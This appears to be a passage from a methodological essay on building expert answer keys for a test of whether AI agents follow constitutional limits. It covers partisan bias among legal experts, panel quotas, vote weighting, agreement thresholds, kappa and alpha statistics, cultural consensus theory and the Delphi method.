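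In the first case, the defendants had left 400 reusable water containers in a desert wildlife preserve on the Mexican border. The question was whether this broke a law against depositing "junk" or "debris". Half the participants read that the defendants were aid workers leaving water for people entering the country illegally, and the other half that they were construction workers building a fence to keep such people out. In the second case, a police officer had leaked confidential information to a family planning centre. The law made it a crime to "knowingly violate" the ban on such leaks, and participants had to decide whether the officer, who hadn't known about the ban, was guilty. In one version the centre gave out free information on birth control and abortion services, and in the other it counselled women on alternatives to abortion.

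The researchers also asked everyone four questions about their values, such as whether the country had gone too far in pushing equal rights. Among members of the public who favoured hierarchy and individualism, 77 per cent found that the aid workers had broken the law, but 41 per cent found that the construction workers had. Among those who favoured equality and collective responsibility, the figures were 52 and 74 per cent respectively.

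Averaged over the two cases, members of the public were 22 percentage points more likely to find a violation when that result suited their values, and law students were 12 points more likely. The estimate for lawyers was 2 points in the same direction (margin of error ±14 points), and for judges it was 5 points in the opposite direction (±12). Neither estimate is distinguishable from zero, but the lawyers' bias could be as large as 16 points, which would be enough to change some reference answers. The judges and lawyers were still politically divided about subjects outside the law, such as climate change and the legalisation of marijuana, so whatever protected them from bias seems to work mainly on legal questions.

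The lawyers showed no sign of political bias in either the police case or the desert case, but they agreed more about the first. In the police case, between 82 and 95 per cent found a violation, depending on their values and the version they read. In the desert case, between 60 and 75 per cent found no violation. With an agreement threshold of 80 per cent, these lawyers would have produced a reference answer for the police case and left the desert case disputed.

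Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie (2017), in *Judicial Politics and Decisionmaking*, reported similar results from a larger set of 25 experiments, which gave more than 2,200 judges hypothetical bankruptcy, criminal and civil cases. The judges' political ideology had either no overall effect or an effect of about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the judges' answers varied). If 50 per cent of one camp would rule for the plaintiff, a gap of that size means that roughly 60 per cent of the other camp would. A mixed panel could usually tolerate this gap, but on a close item it might decide whether the panel reached its threshold.

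### Why real appeals look more political

Studies of actual rulings have found much larger partisan differences. Alma Cohen analysed about 670,000 cases from 35 years of the federal courts of appeals, which usually decide in panels of three judges. In about 550,000 of them one side looked weaker, for instance a prisoner suing a prison or an immigrant facing an immigration agency. Switching from a panel of three Republican appointees to one of three Democratic appointees was associated with a 55 per cent increase in the baseline chance of a ruling for the weaker side. If 20 in 100 such parties won at the baseline, an increase of that size would raise the number to 31. The pattern extended beyond subjects like abortion and capital punishment, where earlier researchers had found partisan voting.

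Cohen also found that replacing a lone Republican appointee with a third Democratic one changed outcomes more than replacing a lone Democratic appointee with a third Republican one, which is relevant to panels that discuss their cases. She suggests that Democratic appointees may be more open to persuasion by a colleague from the other party, more willing to accommodate one, or more prone to reinforce each other when no Republican appointee is on the panel.

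Kahan and colleagues have two objections to studies of this kind. First, people tend to settle or drop disputes when they can predict how a judge would rule, so uncertain cases are overrepresented among those that judges decide. If judges of every political persuasion would agree on 9,999 disputes in 10,000, researchers who looked only at the remaining one would greatly overstate the role of politics. Second, researchers count any link between a judge's politics and her rulings as ideological, even if she is following a legitimate legal philosophy that correlates with her politics.

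Both are good reasons to doubt that judges act as politicians, but they are less reassuring for someone building an answer key. The drafter of a constitutional test also looks for cases that no court has settled, and discards many of the easy ones because they reveal little about an AI system. The items are therefore selected much as litigated cases are, and a panel may divide over them in much the same way. Whether experts split because of bias or sincere legal philosophy also makes little difference to the testers, since either way the reference answer depends on whom they invited.

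Philosophy can affect experts' answers to constitutional questions more than it could in the desert case, where deciding whether a water container was "debris" didn't depend on anyone's theory of how to read an old document. Whether an emergency widens the president's powers may well depend on such a theory. In Martínez and Tobia's survey, three-quarters of the professors accepted or leaned towards the view that appellate judges should sometimes use moral reasoning to decide a case, and moral views tend to follow political ones.

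Kahan and colleagues discuss an older experiment that compared a constitutional question with a more technical one. In 1999 Richard Redding and Dickon Reppucci showed judges and law students social science research on whether the death penalty deters crime. The judges' political views did not affect whether they would admit the research as evidence, but were associated with how much weight they gave it in deciding whether the death penalty was constitutional. Kahan and colleagues think this second result could be proper, since the constitutional question calls for value judgements. This is only one experiment on one subject, but it is closer to the Treasury item than anything about bankruptcy, and it suggests that testers should not expect the small effects in the statutory experiments to apply to constitutional questions.

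The experiments by Kahan and colleagues also covered less than testers need to know, because swapping the parties tests only whether judges favour people they like. Two scholars could each pass that test by giving the same answer about a Republican president as about a Democratic one, and still disagree about every item because one is an originalist and the other isn't.

### A large majority that one camp rejects

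The 2026 survey shows how much this could matter. Bright Line Watch asked how far the United States was meeting the principle that "executive authority cannot be expanded beyond constitutional limits". Of the legal experts, 19 per cent said that it was mostly or fully met, and about 81 per cent did not. If this had been a test item with an agreement threshold of 80 per cent, the reference answer would have been that the executive was not staying within its limits. Yet 75 per cent of legal conservatives said that the principle was being met, compared with 7 per cent of legal liberals.

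The question was about the general state of the country, and a well-drafted item with stated facts would probably divide experts less. But by the same rough conversion as before, the gap is more than two standard deviations, which is at least eight times the largest overall effect that Rachlinski and colleagues reported.

An 80 per cent threshold can't protect a minority that makes up only 14 per cent of the panel. On a panel of twenty with three legal conservatives, the other seventeen have 85 per cent of the vote and can settle any item by themselves. The result also depends on who is invited. If each camp kept voting as it did in the survey, raising the legal conservatives' share to 20 per cent would reduce the majority to 79 per cent, and the item would go from settled to disputed.

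An AI system graded against such an answer key would lose points for an answer that most legal conservatives think is correct. That might be fair if they are wrong. But a government that disliked the test could dismiss it as a poll of liberal law professors, and that description would be fairly accurate based on the survey's figures.

### Quotas

The most direct remedy is to reserve seats, for example ten for legal conservatives and ten for legal liberals. A panel balanced this way would have split 59 to 41 on the question about executive power, and the testers would have known at once that the question was disputed.

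The first difficulty is finding enough conservatives who specialise in constitutional law. The 2026 survey reached 15 legal conservatives by emailing 4,253 professors. If 17 per cent of those 15 specialised in constitutional law, the survey found two or three such people. Finding ten this way would take more than 16,000 invitations, but Martínez and Tobia cite a count of only 9,494 full-time law professors in the country. At Martínez and Tobia's own response rate, about 4,400 invitations might be enough. In practice, testers would approach scholars they already knew of, or ask a body such as the Federalist Society, a network of conservative and libertarian lawyers, to suggest names. This is much quicker, but it lets the testers or the society choose which conservatives are represented, and the same few scholars could end up on every panel.

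Equal numbers also need a justification. A panel split ten-ten gives the views of roughly one expert in seven as much weight as those of the other six. This throws away real information if legal conservatives are rare because most experts have weighed the arguments and found originalism unconvincing, but it corrects a distortion if they are rare because law schools tend to hire people who think like the existing staff. The surveys don't show which explanation is right, and both may be partly true. Testers could reasonably give conservatives fewer than half the seats, such as six of twenty, provided they fix the number before anyone votes.

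Two camps may not be enough either, because an expert who mostly follows precedent belongs in neither. A quota would leave her out or force her to pick a side.

### Reweighting the votes

Testers can change how much each vote counts instead of changing who sits on the panel. If a panel has three legal conservatives and seventeen legal liberals, giving each camp half the total weight makes each conservative's vote count nearly six times as much as a liberal's. Pollsters routinely weight responses this way, and it requires no extra recruitment.

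But three people now decide half the result. If one of them misreads the question, the weighted total moves by almost 17 percentage points. By the usual formula for weighted samples, the panel of twenty is about as precise as an unweighted panel of ten. Weighting also assumes that these three represent legal conservatives, including those who did not answer the invitation.

Weighting also requires the testers to know which camp each expert belongs to. Bright Line Watch left its expert figures unweighted because it had not tracked identities or demographic details. A test panel could keep names private and still record each member's approach to the Constitution. But with only a few conservatives on the panel, colleagues might be able to guess who they were from that record alone.

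### Requiring a majority in each camp

A different rule would keep the overall threshold but also require more than half of each camp to give the same answer. Four results from the Bright Line Watch survey show what this would do. All four reach 80 per cent among legal experts as a whole.

| Answer | All legal experts | Legal conservatives | Legal liberals | Majority in each camp? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
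| Executive authority is not mostly or fully within constitutional limits | 81% | 25% | 93% | No |
| Federal officials under Trump often fail to comply with court orders | 80% | 43% | 86% | No |
| Trump's political appointees at the Justice Department often mislead judges | 86% | 50% | 91% | No |
| The Trump administration uses the Justice Department against its enemies | about 90% | 75% | 99% | Yes |

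The rule would remove three of the four answers. Three-quarters of legal conservatives share the remaining one, so it would be hard to call it a liberal talking point. An answer key built this way would be much harder to dismiss as partisan. Unlike a quota, the rule doesn't require the camps to be the same size.

The third row, at exactly 50 per cent, shows how close the decision can be. Chance matters a great deal in a small camp. Suppose 60 per cent of all legal conservatives would agree with an answer, and the testers draw ten of them at random. There is still a 37 per cent chance that fewer than six will agree, in which case the item fails. With only three legal conservatives on the panel, two people can block any item. So under this rule the testers don't need equal numbers from each camp, but they do need to recruit a decent number from the smaller one.

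It also gives each camp a veto, and experts who know about the veto may use it. A scholar who thinks that AI agents should never refuse a president's order could vote "constitutional" on everything. Testers can discourage this by asking for written reasons and including a few items with obvious answers. The other drawback is that the items most likely to fail are disputes over presidential power, which are a large part of why the test exists.

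A camp's majority can also depend on how a question is worded. Legal conservatives in the survey rated the rule of law higher in 2026 than in 2024, the last year of Biden's presidency. Yet when asked which presidency posed the greater threat to it, 57 per cent chose Trump's second term over Biden's. Bright Line Watch suggests that they may see the rule of law as stronger now but fear more for its future. A rule that depends on whether a camp reaches 50 per cent would settle one wording of the question and leave the other disputed.

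### Pairing scholars to write a joint statement

The National Constitution Center, a museum and educational body in Philadelphia, pairs scholars with different outlooks to write its online guide to the Constitution. It chooses them with advice from the Federalist Society and its liberal counterpart, the American Constitution Society. Instead of voting, the two scholars assigned to each clause write a joint statement of what they agree it means. Each then writes a separate statement about where they differ.

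A pair working on the Treasury item might agree that a president may not permanently refuse to spend money merely because he dislikes the programme, and that he may delay a payment for as long as a statute allows. They might disagree about whether he can time that delay so that the money expires at the end of the fiscal year. This is more useful than a vote of eleven to nine because the drafter learns where the disagreement begins. She could then write one item on each side of that point and expect wide agreement about both.

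The method is slow and depends heavily on the choice of people. Two scholars who get on well may agree about things that most of their allies would reject, and one may be better at arguing. Pairs also have an incentive to write something vague enough for both to sign. Almost everyone would accept "The president must respect Congress's control of spending", but it leaves open whether an AI agent should release the money. Two people also can't show how widely experts agree, which the testers need to know to apply a threshold.

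Pairs would therefore be more useful for writing hypotheticals than for answering them. A legal conservative and a legal liberal could draft each one together, agree on its facts and cut any wording that either thought loaded. A larger panel, with enough members from each camp to make a majority meaningful, could then vote on the answer.

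## How much agreement is enough

Once the experts have voted on the Treasury order, the testers need a rule for deciding whether the votes settle it. With two permitted answers and an odd number of experts who all vote, a simple majority rule always produces a reference answer. The testers would therefore never identify a disputed item, and a vote of six to five would count as much as one of eleven to nil.

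Requiring unanimity has the opposite fault of rejecting clear items. Suppose every expert on the panel thinks the order is unconstitutional, but each has a 5 per cent chance of misreading the question or ticking the wrong box. A panel of ten would be unanimous only 60 per cent of the time, and a panel of twenty only 36 per cent, so inviting more experts makes a clear item more likely to fail. A threshold of eight votes out of ten would pass the same item 99 per cent of the time. Most researchers who poll experts choose a threshold in between, usually 70, 75 or 80 per cent.

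### Where the usual figures come from

The best-known source for a 75 per cent threshold is *Defining consensus* (Diamond, Grant and colleagues, 2014), which reviewed a random sample of 100 Delphi studies published between 2000 and 2009. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously over several rounds. Of the 100 studies, 98 set out to assess consensus but only 72 defined it. The most common definition, which 25 studies used, was the percentage of experts who agreed, and the median threshold was 75 per cent. That median describes what researchers chose and doesn't show that a threshold of 75 per cent gives better answers than one of 65 or 85.

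Later researchers have often treated it as a recommendation anyway. *Global expert consensus on the importance of secondary stroke prevention* adopted 75 per cent because it was the median in that review. Ng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance List for repOrting Bibliometric AnaLyses (GLOBAL)*, cited the same review and chose 80 per cent to strengthen their findings. *Assessing Intellectual Disability in Culturally and Linguistically Diverse Adults* used 85 per cent because its panel was small. Schifano and Niederberger (2025), in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, reviewed 287 studies and found that 81 per cent of them defined consensus as percentage agreement. *Establishing Internationally Accepted Conceptual and Operational Definitions of Social Prescribing* reports that the percentage required ranges from 51 to 100, and that most health researchers who used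 the Delphi method to agree on definitions chose 70, 75 or 80.

The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method, which doctors use to judge when a treatment suits a patient, reaches similar figures in a different way. Its panels use the nine-point scale, divided into thirds (1–3, 4–6 and 7–9). *A conceptual framework and protocol for defining clinical decision support objectives* sets out the standard rules. A panel of eight to ten agrees if no more than two members rate outside the third that contains the median, or middle, rating. On a panel of nine, at least seven members, or 78 per cent, must therefore rate within that third. The panel disagrees if at least three members rate in the bottom third and at least three in the top third. RAND's researchers tried stricter and looser definitions on real ratings before choosing these, so 78 per cent is a convention too.

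Constitutional testers could usefully copy the separate rule for disagreement. Suppose six of nine experts rate the Treasury order 8, close to "clearly unconstitutional". If the other three rate it 5, the panel neither agrees nor disagrees, and the drafter might look for a missing fact. If the other three rate it 2, the panel disagrees, and clarifying the facts is less likely to help. A yes-or-no vote could hide this difference, because it could split six to three in both cases.

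However, medical panels seldom use the 78 per cent rule. They usually call a treatment appropriate if the median rating is at least 7 and the panel does not disagree. A treatment rated 7 by five experts, 5 by two and 2 by two would pass, although only 56 per cent of the panel rated it in the top third of the scale. Testers who cite the RAND/UCLA method in support of a high threshold should say which of its rules they mean.

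The same threshold can also mean different things on different scales. Schifano and Niederberger describe a comparison of scales with three, five and nine points, all with a threshold of 75 per cent. The five-point scale produced the least consensus and the nine-point scale the most. The researchers who ran the comparison counted different numbers of points as agreement on each scale, which may explain part of the difference.

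No percentage is correct in itself, so testers have to decide which mistake would be worse. A low threshold puts more doubtful answers into the key, so an AI system is more likely to lose points for a defensible view. A high threshold discards more items and tends to leave an easier test. Testers should set the threshold before anyone votes. If fifteen of twenty experts call the Treasury order unconstitutional, the item is settled at a threshold of 75 per cent but not at 80, so testers who choose between the two after the vote are deciding the result themselves. In the review by Diamond and colleagues, only 42 of the 86 studies that reported consensus had set a threshold in advance.

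### What eight votes out of ten can show

The testers poll ten experts, but they usually want to know what the whole profession thinks. Chance affects who ends up on the panel, so an answer with modest support in the profession can win a large majority of the votes. If a share *p* of the profession holds an answer, and the testers draw *n* experts at random, the chance that at least *k* of them give it is:

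P(at least *k* votes) = the sum, for *j* from *k* to *n*, of C(*n*, *j*) × *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*)

Here C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* experts from *n*. The table applies the formula to an 80 per cent threshold.

| Share of the profession that holds the answer | 5 experts, 4 votes needed | 10 experts, 8 votes needed | 20 experts, 16 votes needed | 50 experts, 40 votes needed |
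|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 34% | 17% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 70% | 53% | 38% | 24% | 8% |
| 80% | 74% | 68% | 63% | 58% |
| 90% | 92% | 93% | 96% | 99% |

With ten experts and an 80 per cent threshold, an answer that only 60 per cent of the profession holds passes about one time in six. An answer that 70 per cent hold passes 38 per cent of the time, although the threshold is supposed to exclude it, and one that 90 per cent hold passes 93 per cent of the time. Larger panels are better at separating answers above the threshold from those below it, but they hardly help with an answer that has exactly 80 per cent support.

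A panel of ten gives only a rough estimate of the share of the profession that would agree with its answer. If eight of the ten experts say "unconstitutional", the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for that share runs from 44 to 97 per cent. If forty out of fifty say so, it runs from 66 to 90 per cent.

Testers with only ten experts could require nine votes instead. An answer with 60 per cent support would then pass only 5 per cent of the time, but testers would also discard 26 per cent of the items whose answer has 90 per cent support.

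On small panels a percentage threshold can be misleading because votes come in whole numbers. With ten experts, thresholds of 75 and 80 per cent both require eight votes. *Expert Consensus on the Nutrition Care Process in Guatemalan Hospitals* set a threshold of 70 per cent. Its panel changed size between rounds, so the threshold required 12 of 16 experts, then 8 of 11, then 9 of 12, which is between 73 and 75 per cent. Testers should therefore report the number of votes as well as the percentage.

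These calculations assume that the testers draw experts at random and that the experts' answers are independent. Real panels don't meet these assumptions, since experts who join through the same network may share teachers and opinions. If this gives any two members' answers a correlation of just 0.1, then by the usual formula a panel of twenty is worth about seven independent experts. The table therefore overstates what a panel can establish.

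### Why screening lets contested items through

A 17 per cent chance of error sounds tolerable for one item, but a drafter who looks for cases no court has decided may send the panel mostly contested ones. Suppose she writes 100 items. Ninety per cent of the profession would give the same answer on 20 of them, and the profession splits 60 to 40 on the other 80.

A panel of ten with a threshold of eight would pass about 19 of the 20 clear items. It would also pass about 14 of the 80 contested ones, so roughly 44 per cent of the answer key would be questions on which the profession is split. For one of those 14, the reference answer would probably be one that most of the profession rejects, because the panel happened to be drawn mostly from the minority. A panel of twenty with a threshold of sixteen would pass about 19 clear items and 4 contested ones.

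The share of contested items in the key depends heavily on their share among the drafts. If the drafter had written 50 clear items and 50 contested ones, the panel of ten would have passed about 46 of the clear items and 9 of the contested ones. Testers can't tell from the final key what the mix of drafts was, so they should publish the votes on the discarded items too.

Rewriting items can make this worse. If a drafter sends a 60–40 item to three new panels of ten, changing a few words each time but not the legal question, the majority's answer has a 42 per cent chance of passing at least once. When a rewritten item passes, testers can check the result by polling another group of experts who have not seen any version.

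### Agreement across a whole test

A threshold applies to one item at a time. To measure how consistently the experts answered the whole test, researchers usually report a statistic that corrects for chance, because raw agreement can be high even if nobody has thought about the questions. Two experts who tossed coins would agree on about half of all yes-or-no items.

Fleiss' kappa begins with pairs of experts. If five experts answer an item, they make ten pairs. When they split four to one, the four who agree make six matching pairs, so the agreement on that item is 0.6. For *n* experts, of whom *n*₁ choose one answer and *n*₂ the other, the formula is:

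Agreement on an item = [*n*₁(*n*₁ − 1) + *n*₂(*n*₂ − 1)] / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

Let *A* be the average of this figure over all the items. Let *C* be the agreement expected by chance, which is the sum of the squares of each answer's share of all the votes. Then:

Fleiss' kappa = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*)

Krippendorff's alpha compares disagreements instead:

Krippendorff's alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

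For yes-or-no items, the observed disagreement is 1 − *A* if every item has the same number of votes. The expected disagreement is the chance that two votes drawn at random from the whole test, without putting the first one back, differ. Alpha also works when different experts answer different items. On a rating scale, it can count a 1 and a 5 as a worse disagreement than a 4 and a 5.

The next table applies both statistics to two imaginary tests. Each has four items and five experts, and every item reaches an 80 per cent threshold.

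| | Balanced test | Lopsided test |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for "unconstitutional" on the four items | 5, 4, 1, 0 | 5, 4, 4, 5 |
| Average agreement between pairs (*A*) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Share of all votes for "unconstitutional" | 50% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance (*C*) | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.60 | −0.11 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.62 | −0.06 |

The experts agree 80 per cent of the time on both tests, but kappa drops from 0.60 to below zero on the lopsided one. There, 90 per cent of the votes are for "unconstitutional", so two votes picked at random would match 82 per cent of the time, and the experts' agreement is slightly worse than chance.

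The lopsided test is limited because its data can't rule out that the experts disliked every presidential order and voted without reading the items. This doesn't put the law on each item in doubt, since at least four of the five experts gave the same answer every time. The best remedy is to include more orders that the panel is likely to find lawful, which a test of AI agents needs anyway.

Kappa can also be high when the panel is divided on an item. Suppose five experts are unanimous on nine orders, finding five unconstitutional and four constitutional, but split three to two on the Treasury order. Kappa for the ten orders is 0.88, although the panel has not settled the Treasury order. Testers need the vote on each item to build the answer key, and should use kappa or alpha only to describe the whole set.

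### What AIReg-Bench found

The most relevant figure from an AI test comes from a study of compliance with the EU AI Act. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write 120 extracts from the technical documents of fictional AI systems, such as one that scores applicants for credit. Six legal experts (law students, law graduates and qualified lawyers) judged whether the systems complied with particular articles of the Act, with three experts rating each extract from 1 (very low probability of compliance) to 5 (very high). Like a constitutional hypothetical, each extract raised a question that no court had answered, since the courts had not yet interpreted the Act.

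Krippendorff's alpha was 0.651, which Marino and colleagues call moderate agreement, but too low to support strong conclusions. Klaus Krippendorff suggested 0.8 as the normal standard and 0.667 as the minimum for tentative conclusions. The same number would be "substantial" on a popular scale for kappa that Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. Landis and Koch admitted that their divisions were arbitrary, so testers should report the number instead of relying on a label.

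Two of the six experts accounted for much of the disagreement. One tended to rate compliance much lower than the others, and one much higher. Without them, alpha would have been 0.786. Marino and colleagues kept both experts' ratings because they did not want to exclude people after seeing the results. That was sensible, because an expert who is stricter than the rest may be reading the law correctly. If testers want to exclude careless experts, they can set a rule in advance, such as excluding anyone who fails two items with obvious answers.

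The experts' median rating became the reference answer. For one extract about credit scoring, the three experts gave ratings of 1, 5 and 5, so the reference answer was 5, the most confident rating available, even though one expert had chosen the opposite end of the scale. The experts could also mark items as difficult but seldom did. A constitutional panel may do the same, so testers should look at the votes to find the hard cases.

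Three experts are also too few to tell us much about any single item. If 60 per cent of the profession holds an answer, all three experts will give it 22 per cent of the time, more often than a panel of ten would give it eight votes.

AI systems can still agree closely with an answer key of this kind. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, came within one point of the experts' median on 113 of the 120 extracts. The median removes some of the individual experts' biases, so a system may match it better than the experts match one another. The system's score measures how well it reproduces the key, but the experts' disagreement still limits how far anyone should trust the key.

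### Why one reviewer per item is not enough

If only one expert answers each item, the testers can't calculate agreement, because there are no pairs of answers to compare and the formula for agreement on an item becomes zero divided by zero.

Minder and colleagues built ConstitutionEval around their own value document, and three of the researchers checked its answer key. Each judged a separate set of 20 items, so the check could not measure how often they agreed with each other. They could search the document but could not see the reference answers, and they had to justify each choice in writing. All 60 of their answers matched the key.

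The run of 60 matches is good evidence that a careful reader can reach the intended answers. If reviewers disagreed with the key on 5 per cent of items, a run that long would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. But it does not show whether two reviewers would agree with each other on the same item, because no item had a second reviewer.

A little overlap would have helped without requiring more judgements. The same 60 could cover 40 items once and 10 items twice. Ten pairs of judgements would give only a rough estimate of agreement, but they might expose a serious problem. A national constitution has no author to consult, so testers would need several experts on every item.

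### Inferring the answers from the pattern of agreement

Voting gives every expert equal weight, even though some may know the subject much better than others. Anthropologists studying an unfamiliar culture face a harder version of this problem, because they know neither the right answers to their questions nor which informants are knowledgeable. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) showed in *Culture as Consensus* how to estimate both from the pattern of agreement among informants, a method called cultural consensus theory.

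The method assumes that one answer key applies to everybody, that people answer independently, and that each person's chance of knowing the answer is the same for every item. This chance is the person's competence, *D*. Someone who doesn't know an answer guesses, so on a yes-or-no item a person with competence *D* is right with probability *D* + (1 − *D*)/2.

Two people can match because they both know the answer or because at least one of them guesses. If *M* is the share of items on which they match, then on average:

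2*M* − 1 = *D*₁ × *D*₂

The left-hand side is their match rate corrected for guessing. One pair's rate isn't enough to work out two competences, but three experts form three pairs, which is enough to work out all three. Suppose experts A and B agree on 77 per cent of items, A and C on 72.5 per cent, and B and C on 65 per cent. The corrected rates are 0.54, 0.45 and 0.30. Multiplying the two rates that involve A and dividing by the third gives the square of A's competence, 0.81, so A's competence is 0.9. The same method gives 0.6 for B and 0.5 for C.

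The competences then determine how much each vote counts. A is right 95 per cent of the time, so the odds that she is right are 19 to 1, compared with 4 to 1 for B and 3 to 1 for C. If A says "unconstitutional" while B and C say "constitutional", the odds are 19 to 12 in favour of A. A simple vote would choose "constitutional" by two to one, but this method chooses "unconstitutional", with a 61 per cent probability of being correct.

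Romney and colleagues tested the method on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. It estimated each student's competence without the answer key, and these estimates had a correlation of 0.93 with competences based on the students' actual scores. It also recovered the right answer to every question except one about the star of the film *Spartacus*. Most of the students had made the same mistake on that question, which no method that relies on agreement can detect. With four students, two strong and two weak, the method recovered 37 of the 40 answers.

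Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a related method in 1979 for combining the judgments of doctors who assess the same patients. It starts with a guess at the right answers, estimates how often each doctor makes each kind of mistake, uses those estimates to improve the answers, and repeats until the answers stop changing. On a constitutional panel, this could distinguish an expert who often calls lawful orders unlawful from one who makes the opposite mistake. This method too assumes that each item has one right answer.

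### When there are two answer keys

Cultural consensus theory includes a check on whether a single answer key exists. If one does, one quantity, competence, should explain nearly all the agreement between people. Researchers test this with factor analysis, a method for finding the underlying quantities, or factors, that could have produced a table of match rates. Romney and colleagues require the largest factor to be several times as large as the next, and everyone's value on it to be positive. In the students' test, the largest factor was just over five times as large as the next.

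Suppose two legal conservatives and two legal liberals answer ten items. Everyone agrees on seven, and the two camps give opposite answers to the other three, which concern presidential power.

| Pair | Items with the same answer | Corrected match rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two legal conservatives | 10 of 10 | 1.0 |
| Two legal liberals | 10 of 10 | 1.0 |
| One of each | 7 of 10 | 0.4 |

No set of competences fits these figures. The two conservatives match each other perfectly, and so do the two liberals, which requires all four to have a competence of 1. A conservative and a liberal should then also match perfectly, but their corrected rate is only 0.4. In the factor analysis, the largest factor is only about 2.3 times the size of the next, so the panel fails the test for a single answer key. A simple vote also reveals the problem here, and it has the advantage of identifying the three contested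 items, because they end in ties.

The comparison changes if the panel has eight liberals and two conservatives, all voting as before. With a threshold of 80 per cent, the liberals settle all ten items. The consensus method also gives no warning of the split. Everyone's value on the largest factor is now positive, and that factor is more than five times the size of the next, a ratio similar to the students'. The method estimates the liberals' competence at close to 1 and the conservatives' at roughly half that. It treats the conservatives as less knowledgeable, although the data would look the same if they were experts with a different theory of the Constitution.

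For this reason, testers should be very cautious about weighting constitutional scholars' votes by inferred competence. The pattern of agreement across items is still worth examining, because it contains information that the vote on each item leaves out. If a panel of twenty splits sixteen to four on ten items, the four dissenters might be different people each time, which suggests scattered doubts or mistakes. If they are the same four every time, they are probably applying a different answer key.

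Requiring a majority in each camp would catch this when the smaller camp has enough members, though *A Delphi Study to Strengthen Research-Methods Training in Undergraduate Psychology Programs* waived a similar rule for groups of fewer than 12. When the smaller camp has too few members for this rule, testers can at least compare how often experts agree within camps and across them. In the example, experts agree 100 per cent of the time within camps and 70 per cent across them, whether the panel has two liberals or eight.

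## Revising answers over several rounds with the Delphi method

When a panel splits over the Treasury order, the testers can tell the experts how their colleagues voted and why, then ask everyone to vote again. The Delphi method works this way. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed it in the early 1950s for military questions. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes an early trial that used a series of questionnaires instead of a meeting. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs a Soviet attack on the United States would need. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and their last from 167 to 360. The estimates were much closer together by the end, but nobody could check whether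 they had become more accurate.

Khodyakov (2023) lists four features of the method: anonymity, repeated rounds, feedback, and a statistical summary of the group's answers. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, explained the purpose of three of them. Anonymity stops a dominant person from swaying the rest. The feedback is a summary that the organisers control, so it leaves out the irrelevant talk common in meetings. Because the group's answer is a statistic, such as a median or a percentage, nobody has to give in for the exercise to end.

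### The Treasury order over three rounds

Suppose a panel of twenty considers the Treasury order, and agreement requires 80 per cent of the panel, or sixteen votes. In this version, the president tells the AI agent to withhold the money until the emergency ends, but the drafter forgot to say when the money expires.

| Round | "Unconstitutional" | "Constitutional" | Why votes changed |
|---|---|---|---|
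| 1 | 10 | 10 | |
| 2 | 14 | 6 | Three experts learned when the money expires, and one had misread the question |
| 3 | 17 | 3 | One expert found an argument persuasive, and two followed the majority |

After the first round, the drafter reads the experts' reasons. Four of the ten who voted "constitutional" thought the order only delayed the payments, because they assumed the money would still be available after the emergency. A fifth was predicting what the Supreme Court would do. The drafter adds that the money expires on 30 September, before the emergency ends. She also makes it clearer that the question asks for the expert's own view.

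In the second round, each expert sees the new text, their own earlier answer, the vote count and an anonymous list of arguments. Four experts switch to "unconstitutional". One of them points out that the emergency statute quoted in the hypothetical lets the president move money between programmes but does not mention leaving it unspent. The testers add this argument to the list for the third round, and three more experts switch. One of the three cites the new argument, and the other two write that they are happy to go along with the majority.

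Seventeen experts have now voted that the order is "unconstitutional", so that becomes the reference answer. Without the two who went along with the majority, there would have been only fifteen votes, and the item would still be disputed.

### Why the votes converge

When experts change an answer because they had misread the question, the answer key improves, since they are now all answering the question the drafter meant to ask. Changes prompted by a persuasive argument usually improve it too, although experts can also be persuaded by a bad argument. Experts who change their answers just to match the group add votes for an answer but no legal knowledge.

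Anonymity doesn't prevent conformity. Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, reviewed research in social psychology and concluded that some pressure towards consensus remains. They also warn that a panellist's confidence may signal status rather than expertise. In the experiment in *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, people answering multiple-choice questions still influenced each other substantially, even though they saw only a summary of the group's answers.

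When experts switch to the majority answer on a yes-or-no item, they only increase its lead. Conformity therefore never corrects a mistaken majority, but it can carry a disputed item over the threshold. In the single-vote calculations, an answer held by 60 per cent of the profession had a 5 per cent chance of getting sixteen votes out of twenty. If each expert in the minority then has a one-in-four chance of joining the majority, that chance rises to 23 per cent after one more round.

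The best evidence on why people change their answers comes from medicine. Fish, MacLennan and colleagues (2020), in *"Vicarious thinking" was a key driver of score change in Delphi surveys*, studied three surveys in which patients and health professionals rated which outcomes cancer trials should measure. The most common reason people gave for changing a rating was that they had had time to reflect, which made up 23 per cent of the reasons. Another 21 per cent involved considering someone else's point of view, and about two-thirds of those mentioned other people's scores. Only 2 per cent involved understanding the survey or a question differently.

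Following other people's scores can be sensible in such a survey, because a surgeon who sees that patients care a great deal about a side effect has learned something relevant. But if a scholar sees that fourteen colleagues disagree with her and voted "unconstitutional", that may be a good reason to reread the statute, but it is a poor reason to change her vote without rereading it.

### Finding out what moved the votes

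Testers should publish the first-round answers with the final ones, so that readers can see whether the first vote on an item was seventeen to three or ten to ten. If the drafter changed the facts between rounds, as in the Treasury example, testers should also publish both versions of the item, because the panel answered a different question each time.

It would be fairest to ask every expert for a one-sentence reason in every round, whether or not they changed their answer. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes RAND's early procedure, in which only people whose estimates fell outside the middle half of the group's had to defend or reconsider them. This gives busy experts an incentive to move towards the middle. Asking for reasons only from those who change an answer gives them an incentive to stay put.

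However, the reasons experts give for changing their answers are incomplete evidence of why they changed them. In the three medical surveys, only between 29 and 65 per cent of the people eligible to explain a change did so at least once. Some experts may also say that an argument persuaded them when they were actually swayed by the vote count.

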